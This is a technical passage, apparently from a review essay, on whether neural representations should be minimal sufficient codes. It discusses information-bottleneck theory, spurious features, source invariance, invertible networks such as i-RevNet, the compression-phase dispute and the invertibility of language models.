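Here H(p(Y|X)) is the entropy of the posterior as a random variable that depends on the input, which is different from the label noise H(Y|X). Equality holds when the code depends on the input only through the posterior. In the noisy-bit example, the posterior has two equally likely values, so the floor is 1 bit. For the camera whose images are blank half the time, the posterior has three values with probabilities of one quarter, one quarter and one half, so the floor is 1.5 bits, which matches the minimal code in that example.

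Using I(X;Y) as the floor is an easy mistake. Nikolaou's earlier work called a code ideal if it was a deterministic function of the input with I(Z;X) = I(X;Y). The new paper proves that, for labels with two classes, such a code exists only if the labels have no noise or the input carries no information about them.

In Nikolaou's running example, the input consists of a number from 0 to 7 and sixteen irrelevant bits, 19 bits in all. The label records whether the number is at least 4, but it is wrong 20 percent of the time for even numbers and 10 percent of the time for odd ones. I(X;Y) is only about 0.4 bits. The posterior has four equally likely values, so a sufficient code must carry at least 2 bits about the input. If I(X;Y) were used as the floor instead, even a minimal sufficient code would seem to carry about 1.6 bits of irrelevant information.

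With the new floor, the theorem holds for noisy labels too. Write T for the posterior and treat T as the task variable. Every input determines its own posterior, so there is no label noise and no residual. The surplus I(Z;X) − H(T) then equals the code's information about some nuisance that is independent of T. This nuisance is independent of Y as well, because once T is known, the rest of the input has no bearing on Y. Any surplus above the floor is therefore irrelevant information that a better code would lack. Conversely, since one can compute T from every sufficient code, no sufficient code can have less information about any nuisance than T has. (This assumes that H(T) is finite, which generally fails when the posterior varies continuously.)

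Kalburge and Lengyel define sufficiency in terms of the posterior, which is the right target. However, their claim that a minimal sufficient code is necessarily invariant to all nuisance variation is too strong. In cue combination, the gain affects the width of the posterior, so even a minimal code has to keep some information about the gain. The theorem guarantees only that the code keeps no more of this information than sufficiency requires.

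### Features that predict the label

Minimality offers much less protection against spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. These features are not independent of Y, so they are not nuisances by this definition and the bound does not apply to them.

Achille and Soatto considered a looser definition, in which a nuisance is any variable that adds no information about the label Y once the input X is known. They rejected it because, when X determines Y, every variable would count as a nuisance, including the object in the photograph. Requiring a nuisance to be independent of Y avoids this problem, but then no feature correlated with Y can count as a nuisance, even if the correlation is an accident of data collection.

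Suppose a network has to recognise cows, which appear in half of the photographs. The animal's shape indicates the right answer 90 percent of the time. The lighting does so 80 percent of the time, because cows are usually photographed in sunshine and other animals in shade. The two cues err independently. If the shape suggests a cow, the probability of a cow is 97 percent in sunshine and 69 percent in shade. A sufficient code has to preserve this difference, so even a minimal sufficient code retains information about the lighting.

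The problem is worse if sunshine predicts the label perfectly in the training data while shape is only 90 percent reliable. The minimal sufficient code then keeps only the sunshine and discards the shape. When the network is later given images of cows in the shade, it no longer has the shape information it needs to recognize them.

If shape alone determines the label, an imperfect correlation between sunshine and the label adds no information, so a minimal code drops sunshine. Minimality can therefore remove a correlated feature when the rest of the input makes it redundant. If shape and sunshine both predict the label perfectly, a minimal code has one bit that could have come from either, and no measurement on the training data can show which.

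Researchers who want to remove spurious features therefore use other evidence. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) study linear models when the data distribution changes. They combine a bottleneck with a second constraint that favours features whose relation to the label stays the same across several training environments. They prove that, when these stable features contain all the information about the label, the combination fixes some important failures of the second constraint alone.

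*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) describes cases in which the features learned with an information bottleneck are still spurious. It proposes altering the extracted feature and checking whether the information that determines the label remains. If it does, the extracted feature was spurious. This check requires labels for the altered examples, which the training data alone cannot provide.

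If lighting is independent of the label in the world but happens to correlate with it in a few hundred training photographs, a code that is minimal for the true distribution discards the lighting. Achille and Soatto have this benefit in mind when they describe networks that fit spurious correlations between nuisances and the task. But minimality has to be judged by the true distribution, because each input in a training set usually appears once with a single label, which makes the labels look noiseless even when many of them are wrong.

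Nikolaou shows that any classifier that reproduces its training labels exactly, including the wrong ones, satisfies the older criterion for an ideal code. Five such classifiers each scored 0.99 out of 1 on it. On new data, their error rates exceeded the best achievable rate by 0.1 to 13 percentage points.

### The choice of task variable

Whether a code is minimal also depends on how the task is defined. In the three-bit example, (Y, N1) has one bit too many if the task is to report Y, but it is minimal if the task is to report both Y and N1. Z = Y is minimal for the first task but insufficient for the second.

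Even when everyone agrees on the question, whether a code is minimal can depend on the kind of answer required. In Nikolaou's example, a classifier that only has to give its best guess needs 1 bit, for whether the number is at least 4. If it also has to give the right probability, it needs a second bit, for whether the number is even. The 2-bit code is therefore minimal for giving the right probability but has one surplus bit for giving the best guess.

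A network's training objective does not always determine the target for this test. Orhan and Ma trained their networks only to give an estimate, but Kalburge and Lengyel take the posterior as the target because they are asking whether the networks represent uncertainty.

Whether a code counts as minimal depends on the chosen target, as Kalburge and Lengyel's version of the Kalman filtering task shows. A recurrent network tracks a drifting signal through measurements whose noise level changes from trial to trial. Kalburge and Lengyel define the target as the posterior over the signal's current value, averaged over the possible noise levels. By that standard, anything else the network has inferred about the noise level is surplus. But an ideal network would keep this information to weight the next measurement correctly, so its code would be minimal only for a target that includes both the signal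 and the noise level.

A brain has no training objective that experimenters can consult. Kalburge and Lengyel require minimality only of particular circuits, and they expect early sensory areas to preserve their input. The experimenter still has to decide what a given circuit is for. If a monkey sorts patterns by orientation, neurons that also carry colour fail the test for that task, even though the monkey may use colour in another task, such as finding fruit.

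## The view that irrelevant information may stay if later stages can ignore it

When a monkey sorts patterns by orientation, a visual area can keep information about colour because the neurons that control sorting can ignore it. If the area discarded colour, later areas would lack information they may need for finding fruit.

This argument gets stronger as the number of possible tasks grows, because a code has to be sufficient for every task it will serve. If the next task could be any question about the input, a sufficient code must let one recover the whole input, so even a minimal code keeps everything. A system that doesn't know its future tasks therefore has good reason to delete very little. On this view, a layer only has to make the task quantity easy to read, and it may keep anything else that later stages can ignore.

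### Strong and weak representations

Kalburge and Lengyel defend minimality but accept that deleting information may be a mistake when future tasks are uncertain. They therefore distinguish strong from weak probabilistic representations. A strong representation encodes the posterior and discards everything else about the input, so later neurons cannot recover it. A weak representation may keep other features of the input, as long as the posterior is easy to read from a linear subspace, meaning a limited set of weighted sums of the activity. The other features then lie in the readout's null space, the set of all changes in activity that do not affect its output.

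The distinction applies to any task quantity. Suppose a layer has two units with activity

Z = (Y + N, N),

and a later neuron reads them with weights 1 and −1. Its output is (Y + N) − N = Y. If Y = 3 and N = 5, the activity is (8, 5) and the output is 3. If N drops to −2, the activity becomes (1, −2) and the output is still 3. Both units have changed, but the changes cancel. Raising N by 1 always moves the activity by (1, 1), which is the null direction of this readout because 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0.

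The layer is not invariant to N even though the output is, because a second neuron with weights 0 and 1 would recover N exactly. If the task changed to reporting N, the system would need only this new readout. If the layer had kept only Y, the system would have to get N from an earlier stage.

Later stages need accurate weights to ignore N. With a weight of 1 on Y + N and −0.9 on N, the output is Y + 0.1N. If N varies a hundred times as much as Y, this output mostly reflects N. This can't happen if the layer has already deleted N.

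### Source invariance

In *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) propose two other criteria for a probabilistic representation, each addressing an ambiguity in the usual evidence.

They call the first ambiguity representational indeterminacy. Suppose a pedestrian trusts her estimate of a car's speed less at night, and some of her neurons respond more strongly in the dark. The neurons might represent her uncertainty about the speed, or just darkness. A decoder could extract the uncertainty in either case. The ambiguity also affects the monkey experiment by Walker and colleagues, even though they compared trials with the same contrast. The monkey's estimate of the contrast could still vary between those trials, and visual cortex might represent that estimate, leaving a later area to work out the uncertainty.

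A representation is source invariant if it encodes how much uncertainty there is but not what caused it. To test this in visual cortex, one could find combinations of contrast, darkness and stripe width that make a pattern's orientation equally hard to judge. The neurons should respond the same way to all these combinations, and a decoder should not be able to tell which one the animal saw. Lippl and colleagues add a second check, that the response should not change when only uncertainty about another property, such as colour, changes.

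They also allow for degrees of source invariance, since a population may well encode both uncertainty and its causes. For this case they suggest training a decoder on one source of uncertainty, such as low contrast, to predict something that depends on uncertainty, such as the error rate, and then testing it on another source, such as darkness. If the decoder gives similar predictions for equally uncertain stimuli, the population represents uncertainty to a useful degree, even if some information about the source remains.

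### Probabilistic transfer

The other ambiguity, model indeterminacy, arises because almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of assumptions. Suppose the pedestrian estimates a car's speed as

a/(1 + a) × usual speed + 1/(1 + a) × measured speed,

where a is larger when visibility is worse. This could be a rule of thumb that she uses without any notion of probability. But it is also the correct Bayesian estimate if speeds are normally distributed with variance 1 and measurement errors with variance a. Her behaviour on this one task can't show which description is right.

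Probabilistic transfer addresses the ambiguity with a second task. Lippl and colleagues propose one experiment in which people judge whether an arrow is rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from a striped pattern. They can also decline to answer and take a small, certain reward. From their choices under many viewing conditions, the researchers infer what probabilities each person seems to be using. The same people then learn a version in which they can't decline and one answer pays more when correct. They practise this version under only a few viewing conditions and are tested under the rest. If the probabilities inferred from the first task predict their choices in the test, a rule of thumb becomes a much less plausible explanation.

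The second task has to involve a calculation that has no obvious explanation without probability, such as taking an expected value. Suppose someone learns to report x² when x is known exactly, and later sees x only through noise, so that x has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The expected value of x² is 3² + 1² = 10, while squaring the best estimate of x gives 9. Another such calculation is finding the most likely value of a transformed variable. If x is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the most likely value of eˣ is exp(μ − σ²), not exp(μ).

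Lippl and colleagues don't count cue combination as a test of probabilistic transfer, because a system that adds two scores and picks the best total can give the same answers without representing probabilities. By their standard, Orhan and Ma's three-cue test doesn't qualify.

Neither criterion requires that the input be unrecoverable. Probabilistic transfer concerns how later computations use the uncertainty, so a layer could support it while keeping every pixel. Strict source invariance requires the layer to lose the cause of the uncertainty, but the layer may keep anything unrelated to that cause.

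### What each criterion implies about the copying network

In cue combination, suppose the first population has a gain of 25 and the second a gain of 5. Swapping the gains doesn't change the average number of spikes or the typical width of the posterior. But in the copying layer, the swap moves most of the spikes from one set of 50 units to the other. A decoder can then easily tell which cue was unreliable, so the layer is not source invariant in the strict sense.

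It may still pass the graded test. The total spike count determines the width of the posterior, so a decoder that has learned to sum all the counts will estimate the uncertainty correctly whichever population is unreliable.

The copying layer is also a weak representation in this task, because the log posterior is linear in the spike counts. With Gaussian tuning curves, the readout needs only the total spike count and the sum of the counts weighted by each neuron's preferred value, so the other 98 of the 100 input dimensions lie in the readout's null space.

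| What the layer keeps in cue combination | Can a linear readout give the log posterior? | Strictly source invariant? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spike counts only | yes | no | no |
| The log posterior and the spike counts | yes | no | no |
| The log posterior and an unrelated colour | yes | yes | no |
| The log posterior only | yes | yes | yes |

Strict source invariance and minimality give different results for the layer that keeps an unrelated colour. Source invariance seems the better criterion for judging whether the layer represents uncertainty, since it can do so while also encoding the colour. But the layer is not invariant to irrelevant input, and only minimality detects this without the experimenter having to think of colour.

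Probabilistic transfer cannot show whether the copying layer represents probabilities, because the later stages could do all the inference, as in the three-cue test. Lippl and colleagues therefore use transfer to test whether an animal uses probabilities, and source invariance to find where in the brain it represents them.

### InfoMax and the connections between brain areas

Under the InfoMax principle, which Linsker described in 1988, a processing stage should preserve as much information about its input as its constraints allow. In *The information bottleneck as a principle underlying multi-area cortical representations during decision-making*, Kleinman, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat InfoMax and the information bottleneck as competing accounts of cortex. They suggest that keeping the extra information adds redundancy, so that damage to one area does less harm, and lets each area contribute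 to many different behaviours.

One experiment compared the two principles by showing a monkey a checkerboard of red and green squares between a red target and a green one. The monkey had to reach for the target that matched the more common colour. The targets swapped sides at random, so the colour alone didn't predict the direction of the reach. Under InfoMax, areas close to the motor output should still carry the colour and the positions of the targets, while under the bottleneck they should carry only the direction. The recordings favoured the bottleneck in one premotor area, but they came from a single task, so they can't show what the area would keep if the monkey also needed colour for something else.

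When a later area lacks colour information, the earlier area may still hold it and not pass it on. Kleinman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making*, studied how this could happen in an artificial network with three recurrent areas trained on the same task. A decoder identified the colour with 93 percent accuracy from the first area but only 51 percent from the third, where chance is 50 percent. The recurrent connections within the first area did not suppress colour information and if anything amplified it.

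The loss happened mainly in the connections between areas. The activity pattern that encoded direction lined up with the pattern the connections transmitted most strongly. The colour pattern lined up no better than a random one would, which was enough to make it fade. The network had not specifically placed colour in the null space, so later stages may be able to ignore irrelevant information without the precise cancellation in the two-unit example.

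A reviewer of *A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making* observed that a linear readout could already extract the decision from the first area of the network and from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, so no other area was needed just to extract it. This supports the view that a population can be useful for a task while it still contains irrelevant information. Whether that information has been ignored or deleted also depends on which area is examined. If the connections from the first area don't transmit colour, the first area still has the colour information, but any area that depends on those connections does not.

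### Invertible image classifiers

In a more extreme example, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that discards nothing until its final step, which turns the last layer's activity into class scores. Many researchers had believed that image classifiers work well because they gradually discard irrelevant detail.

Each block of the network divides its activity into two halves, a and b. Leaving aside some rearranging, it outputs

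(b, a + F(b)),

where F is a learned function. To undo the step, one takes b from the first half of the output, computes F(b) and subtracts it from the second half. If F(b) = b², for example, the block turns (3, 2) into (2, 7), and one recovers a as 7 − 2² = 3. F itself need not be invertible. Squaring can't distinguish 2 from −2, but this does no harm because the output also contains b.

Ordinary networks also lose information when they shrink the image, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. i-RevNet instead moves neighbouring values into separate channels, which makes the grid smaller but keeps every value.

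Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared them with two standard designs.

| Network | Keeps all input information until the final step? | Error (percent) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | no | 24.7 | 26 |
| RevNet | no | 25.2 | 28 |
| i-RevNet, larger version | yes | 24.7 | 181 |
| i-RevNet, smaller version | yes | 26.7 | 29 |

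The larger version matched ResNet but needed about seven times as many parameters. The smaller version had about as many parameters as RevNet, but its error rate was 1.5 percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the gap to fewer channels in the early layers and think further tuning could narrow it. When they ran the smaller version backwards, it reconstructed the ImageNet validation images with an average relative error of about three parts in a million.

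*Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (2019) describes a similar 110-layer network for CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes. This network also reconstructs its inputs almost exactly and ends in a linear readout. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, while the readout uses at most ten weighted sums, so at least 3,062 dimensions of the final activity have no effect on the class scores.

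i-RevNet keeps all the information in its input but reorganises it. Jacobsen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity at different depths, using 100 of the classes. Both a linear classifier and one that copied the label of the most similar training image became more accurate with depth, much as they did for ResNet. In the final layer, after averaging over positions in the image, about 200 dimensions were enough for nearly full accuracy.

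These networks disprove the claim that a classifier's hidden layers must delete irrelevant information for it to be accurate. They don't contradict Achille and Soatto's theorem, which isn't about whether accurate networks have to be minimal. They also don't show that ordinary networks keep all the information in their input, since Jacobsen and colleagues had to design theirs specially to be invertible. As *PIE* (2021) points out, i-RevNet is invertible only up to its last layer, and the final class scores lose information. Whether deleting irrelevant information makes a network more robust is a separate question.

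Information that is recoverable in principle may also be hard for a later stage to use. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how strongly the final layer responds to small changes in a typical image. About 10,000 of the roughly 150,000 independent directions of change accounted for 97 percent of the total squared response, so changes in most directions barely affected the layer's activity. The exact inverse can still recover them because the computation has almost no noise. In a brain, random variation in firing could easily mask such small effects, and the information would be lost even though no neuron was wired to remove it.

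### Which stage does the filtering

Defenders of minimality can reply that a weak representation only shows that a later stage could filter out the irrelevant information. Suppose one microphone picks up a voice, Y, plus the hum of a fan, N, and another picks up only the hum. A layer that copies this input, (Y + N, N), is a weak representation of the voice, but it removes none of the hum. The readout removes the hum by subtracting the second signal from the first. Kalburge and Lengyel say that weak representations in general make later probabilistic computation easier but do not perform it.

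This reply is right about filtering, but a layer that keeps everything may still contribute to classification. The later layers of i-RevNet make the classes much easier to separate than they were in the original pixels, so they complete much of the classification task without becoming invariant.

The experimenter's decoder may also differ from the real next stage. In the two-unit example, the experimenter may find that weights of 1 and −1 give Y exactly, while the next neuron uses 1 and −0.5 and so outputs Y + 0.5N. The units still form a weak representation, but the system doesn't use it to remove N completely.

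### Intervening on activity

Researchers can test whether later stages use the retained information by changing the activity directly and watching the output. In the two-unit example, adding (1, 1) to the activity is equivalent to raising N by 1 while keeping Y fixed. If the output doesn't change, the next stage ignores N. As a control, they should also add (1, 0), which raises Y by 1. If that has no effect either, the next stage may not be using the layer at all, or the intervention may be too weak.

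An experimenter trying to change N can easily choose the wrong direction. Because the second unit alone gives N, they might add (0, 1) to the activity, see the output fall by 1, and conclude that the system uses N in its answer. But this intervention also changes Y. The activity (8, 5) stands for Y = 3 and N = 5, while (8, 6) stands for Y = 2 and N = 6. The weights that read a variable can point in a different direction from the one in which the activity moves when that variable changes. It is safer to record the activity for two inputs that differ only in N and add the difference between them.

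In their three-area networks, Kleinman and colleagues perturbed the readout weights instead of the activity. This tests how robust the output is to errors in the weights, but it doesn't show whether the original readout uses colour. Testing that would require changing the colour-related activity in the first area after the network has settled on a direction, then seeing whether its choice changes. Changing the activity earlier wouldn't work as a test, because choosing the correct direction depends on the colour.

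Such experiments are straightforward in an artificial network because the experimenter can set the activity of every unit. In a brain, stimulation usually affects many neurons at once, so changing a single variable is hard. Large changes can also produce activity patterns that never occur naturally, and a later stage might respond to those even if it normally ignores the variable.

An intervention that has no effect on one task also doesn't show that the information is useless. To rule out a use for colour in finding fruit, the experimenter would have to repeat the same change while the monkey looks for fruit. If changing the colour-related activity doesn't affect the monkey's sorting but sends it to the wrong fruit, its brain does use the colour information.

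## Whether minimality can be measured in a real network

Interventions can show whether later stages use irrelevant information, but a test for minimality has to measure how much of it a layer contains. The direct method is to compute I(Z;X), subtract the number of bits a sufficient code needs, and check whether anything is left. This works in a simple case such as three coin flips, but in most artificial networks I(Z;X) is either infinite or the same for every layer.

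### Infinite and constant values

Most artificial networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activity. If the input is continuous, the activity usually is too. If a unit can take any value between 0 and 1, its value has infinitely many decimal places, and each can carry information about the input.

*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that I(Z;X) is then infinite for almost every choice of weights. The theorem covers several common activation functions, which turn a unit's weighted sum into its output. These include tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and leaky ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Ordinary ReLU outputs zero for every negative sum, so a range of inputs may produce identical activity, and I(Z;X)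 can be finite.

Treating a data set as the complete list of possible inputs avoids infinite values. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(Z;X) is at most log₂ 4096 = 12 bits. But Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that with tanh units the value is exactly 12 bits for almost all weights, because different inputs practically never produce exactly the same activity. Trained and untrained networks therefore get the same score, as do the first and last layers.

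Invertible recoding also leaves I(Z;X) unchanged, which is why I(Z;X) couldn't distinguish (Y, N1) from (Y xor N1, N1). Amjad and Geiger give a similar pair of classifiers with the same I(Z;X) and the same I(Z;Y), where a simple threshold separates the classes in only one of them.

The scale of the activity makes no difference either. Suppose a unit carries only a nuisance N, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. Without noise, the unit has infinite information about N. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces this to

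½ log₂(1 + 0.01²/0.1²) = ½ log₂ 1.01 ≈ 0.007 bits.

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Information about N (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | infinite |
| 0.001 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 |

The same nuisance can therefore appear large or negligible. Multiplying N by 100 before adding noise of 0.1 also gives 3.3 bits, so the result depends on how large the noise is relative to the activity.

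### The dispute over the compression phase

These problems became widely known through a dispute about what happens during training. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small tanh networks to classify 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs. To estimate mutual information, they divided each unit's output range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin the output fell in.

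Early in training, the layers quickly gained information about the label. For most of the remaining training, the estimate of I(Z;X) slowly fell, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the compression phase. They attributed compression to the random fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent, which bases each update on a small sample of the data. They believed compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep networks. The trained layers were very close to the theoretical optimum of the information bottleneck. If this held in general, ordinary training would bring networks close to minimality without a special penalty.

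But the true I(Z;X) can't have fallen, since with 4,096 discrete inputs and tanh units it stays at 12 bits for almost all weights. When Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the estimate with smaller and smaller bins, it approached 12 bits throughout training. The entropy of the binned activity had fallen instead.

Suppose a unit's weighted sum is 1 for one input and 2 for another. Its outputs are tanh 1 = 0.76 and tanh 2 = 0.96, which are in different bins. If training triples the weights, the sums become 3 and 6, and the outputs become 0.995 and 0.99999. Both outputs are now in the top bin, which runs from 0.933 to 1, so the estimate falls, even though each input could still be worked out from its exact output.

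Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, argued that the compression phase depends mainly on the activation function. They found it with tanh but not with linear units or ReLU. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so it spreads over more bins of a fixed size as the weights grow. They also reproduced the compression phase with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step, so the fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent were not the cause.

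Compression was not reliably linked to generalisation either. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) describes two deep linear networks from Saxe and colleagues, one that generalised well and one that overfitted. Neither showed compression, but a tanh network that overfitted badly did.

Later work showed that saturation isn't the whole explanation. Goldfeld and colleagues observed compression in a small leaky-ReLU network, which cannot saturate, after adding noise. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes estimators that adjust to the range of the activity. Geiger reports that compression appeared with these estimators in some ReLU networks but not on average. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists other studies that found two phases, including one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten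 digits. Geiger warns that results from different estimators aren't comparable, because the estimators measure different things under the same name.

The clearest evidence comes from networks whose units have only two possible outputs, because I(Z;X) is then finite. Geiger reviews a study that trained such a network on the same task as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. Its units fired at random with probabilities set by the weights, so the researchers could calculate the information exactly. I(Z;X) rose throughout training, even when the training objective penalised it. In another study, with binary weights and deterministic units, layers compressed their input while learning the labels. Neither study found a separate compression phase.

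Goldfeld and colleagues think the binned estimates reflected a real effect of training, which moves a network's representations of same-class inputs closer together. They illustrate this with a single noisy tanh neuron that has to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. If the four inputs are equally likely and their outputs are far apart relative to the noise, the output carries 2 bits about the input. Once training has pushed the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 together, only about 0.8 bits remain. With much more noise, those three outputs are indistinguishable from the start, so the information rises as the classes separate and never falls.

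A binned estimate can miss even this clustering when a layer is wide. Goldfeld and colleagues used just two bins per unit in a convolutional network trained on MNIST, and the entropy in every layer stayed near log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, the maximum for 10,000 images. One layer had 128 units and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of bins, so two images rarely shared one. The distances between the images' representations still showed clustering in the later layers.

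Another finding by Saxe and colleagues may be the most useful result of the dispute for minimality. When only part of the input was relevant to the task, the hidden layers did compress the irrelevant part while learning the task, though the total information about the input could rise at the same time. A curve of total I(Z;X) can therefore hide the loss of irrelevant information that a minimality test is meant to detect.

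By 2025, there was little doubt about the technical point. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (Armano, 2025) recounts the objections to the compression phase and assumes that all variables have been discretized, partly because mutual information could otherwise be infinite. The 2017 curves are not good evidence that ordinary training produces minimal codes. Geiger goes further, concluding that minimality appears unnecessary because networks that are almost invertible on their data still classify it well. i-RevNet also supports this conclusion about accuracy, but neither result shows that such networks are invariant.

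### Language models that distinguish every prompt

The problem of constant values also affects large language models. These models receive text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token from the activity at the last one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activity at the last token. The theorem applies to standard decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, if training starts from random weights and takes a finite number of gradient steps of limited size.

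Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between two prompts' activity as a function of the weights. Because the network's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), the squared distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, where randomly drawn weights have zero probability of falling. They rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activity. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so almost every choice of weights gives all of them different activity. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a step of gradient descent cannot map a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none.

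The theorem has exceptions. For example, swapping two tokens changes nothing if they have exactly the same internal code. So Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two prompts was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, both well above the collision threshold of one millionth.

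They also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt token by token, trying candidates until one reproduces the observed activity. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. SIPIT needs the activity at every position of a layer. Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that these models are invertible only for a restricted set of inputs. An arbitrary input generated to give nearly the same output need not resemble the original.

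Suppose the task is to say whether a prompt is in English or French. A strictly minimal code would represent all clearly English prompts identically, because they have the same posterior. But by the theorem, a transformer almost surely gives each prompt different activity, so I(Z;X) equals H(X). This is true even before training, so a strict test would reject nearly every such model for this task, and the rejection would give no information about what the model had learned.

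Whether a code is minimal is less clear when the task is to predict the next token. If every prompt leads to a slightly different probability distribution over next tokens, a sufficient code has to distinguish every prompt, so an injective code could be minimal. But the distributions for two prompts may differ only in the tenth decimal place, and few people would want a test of invariance to depend on that. A usable test has to ignore differences that are small enough.

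### Adding noise

Noise makes small differences disappear. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes noise that is part of the network from noise or binning that researchers add only to measure information. In the noisy networks of Goldfeld and colleagues, each hidden layer passes its noise on to the next, so later layers cannot recover information destroyed by the noise.

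If the noise exists only in the measurement, the network itself still has the fine differences. Estimates can then appear to violate the data processing inequality. In Geiger's example, a wide layer following a narrow one seemed to have more information about the input only because it had more combinations of bins.

Building noise into a network changes it, so a minimality result for the noisy network doesn't automatically apply to the original. Goldfeld and colleagues tested the effect of noise on an MNIST network, and small amounts did little harm. The network made about 50 errors on the validation images with no noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 with 0.2 and about 2,200 with 0.5.

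Noise makes the information finite, but it is still hard to estimate because the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of units. Even for a small network with at most ten units per hidden layer, Goldfeld and colleagues' guarantee required 4 billion samples to keep the error within about 10 percent of the plotted range. They used 4 million after checking that the estimate no longer changed.

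A variational bound is cheaper. It replaces the unknown distribution of the activity, p(z), with a simpler one, q(z), that the researcher chooses:

I(Z;X) ≤ E[D(p(z|x) ‖ q(z))].

The right-hand side exceeds the true value by the divergence between p(z) and q(z), so a poor choice of q makes the code look less compressed than it is. In the example with N, where the noise has standard deviation 0.1, the noisy activity has variance 0.0101. If q is a normal distribution with that variance, the bound is exact, at 0.007 bits. If q has variance 0.02, the bound is 0.14 bits, about twenty times the true value. It is still a valid upper bound, which is the kind of bound needed to show that a code contains little surplus information.

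Researchers also use such bounds to train networks with a bottleneck. Amjad and Geiger attribute these networks' success to the noise and the replacement objectives, because the original objective would be infinite or constant.

Sufficiency still has to be checked when the value is finite. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, consider a code that outputs the correct label with some probability and a constant otherwise. When the input determines the label, this code is optimal by the information bottleneck criterion. All its information about the input is also information about the label, but the code achieves this partly by discarding the label at random.

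### Conserved Differential Information

Cvitkovic and Koliander avoid noise by replacing mutual information with a quantity that stays finite for deterministic networks. For a layer Z = f(X), they define Conserved Differential Information as

C(X, f(X)) = h(f(X)) − E[log₂ J(X)].

Here h is differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. J measures how much f stretches or shrinks small regions around each input. Subtracting its logarithm cancels changes in entropy due only to stretching.

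Let X be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so that h(X) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If f doubles X, the output ranges from −2 to 2 and has a differential entropy of 2 bits. Since J = 2, subtracting log₂ 2 gives C = 1 bit, so no information has been lost. If f takes the absolute value, the output ranges from 0 to 1 and has a differential entropy of 0. Here J = 1, so the correction is zero and C is 0, one bit less than h(X) because f discards the sign of X.

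C obeys a data processing inequality. Applying a further function g never raises C, and leaves it unchanged only if g is invertible almost everywhere. But Cvitkovic and Koliander state the inequality only for functions with the same output space, and it can fail when the output spaces differ. Suppose the input has two independent parts, uniformly distributed over ranges of 1 and 0.01. Their differential entropies are 0 and −6.6 bits. Keeping both parts gives C = −6.6, while keeping only the first gives C = 0. Since dropping a part can raise C, one cannot use C to compare layers of different widths.

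Scale also remains a problem, because multiplying a nuisance by a millionth is invertible and so leaves C unchanged, even if no later neuron could detect the result. C is good for detecting folds and merges, but much less useful for deciding whether a distinction is large enough to matter.

Cvitkovic and Koliander also relax the definition of minimality, so that a code counts as minimal if no further function from a chosen family, such as the functions one network design can compute, could discard more without losing sufficiency. Training with this objective took about eight times as long as ordinary training, because calculating J requires many extra passes through the network.

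### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, instead ask what a limited decoder can learn from the activity. One first chooses a family V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information that Z has about Y is

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z),

where H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any decoder in V achieves with access to Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information.

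The code (Y xor N1, N1) has 1 bit of mutual information with Y, but a linear classifier can use none of it. If the next layer computes Y, the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. Processing can therefore increase usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information. This matches the intuition that networks do something valuable when they make a label easy to read.

An injective network can have little usable information about a nuisance, so it no longer fails the test of minimality automatically. But every result depends on V, the set of allowed decoders. Tests of decoding have the same difficulty, though here the restriction on decoders is an explicit part of the definition.

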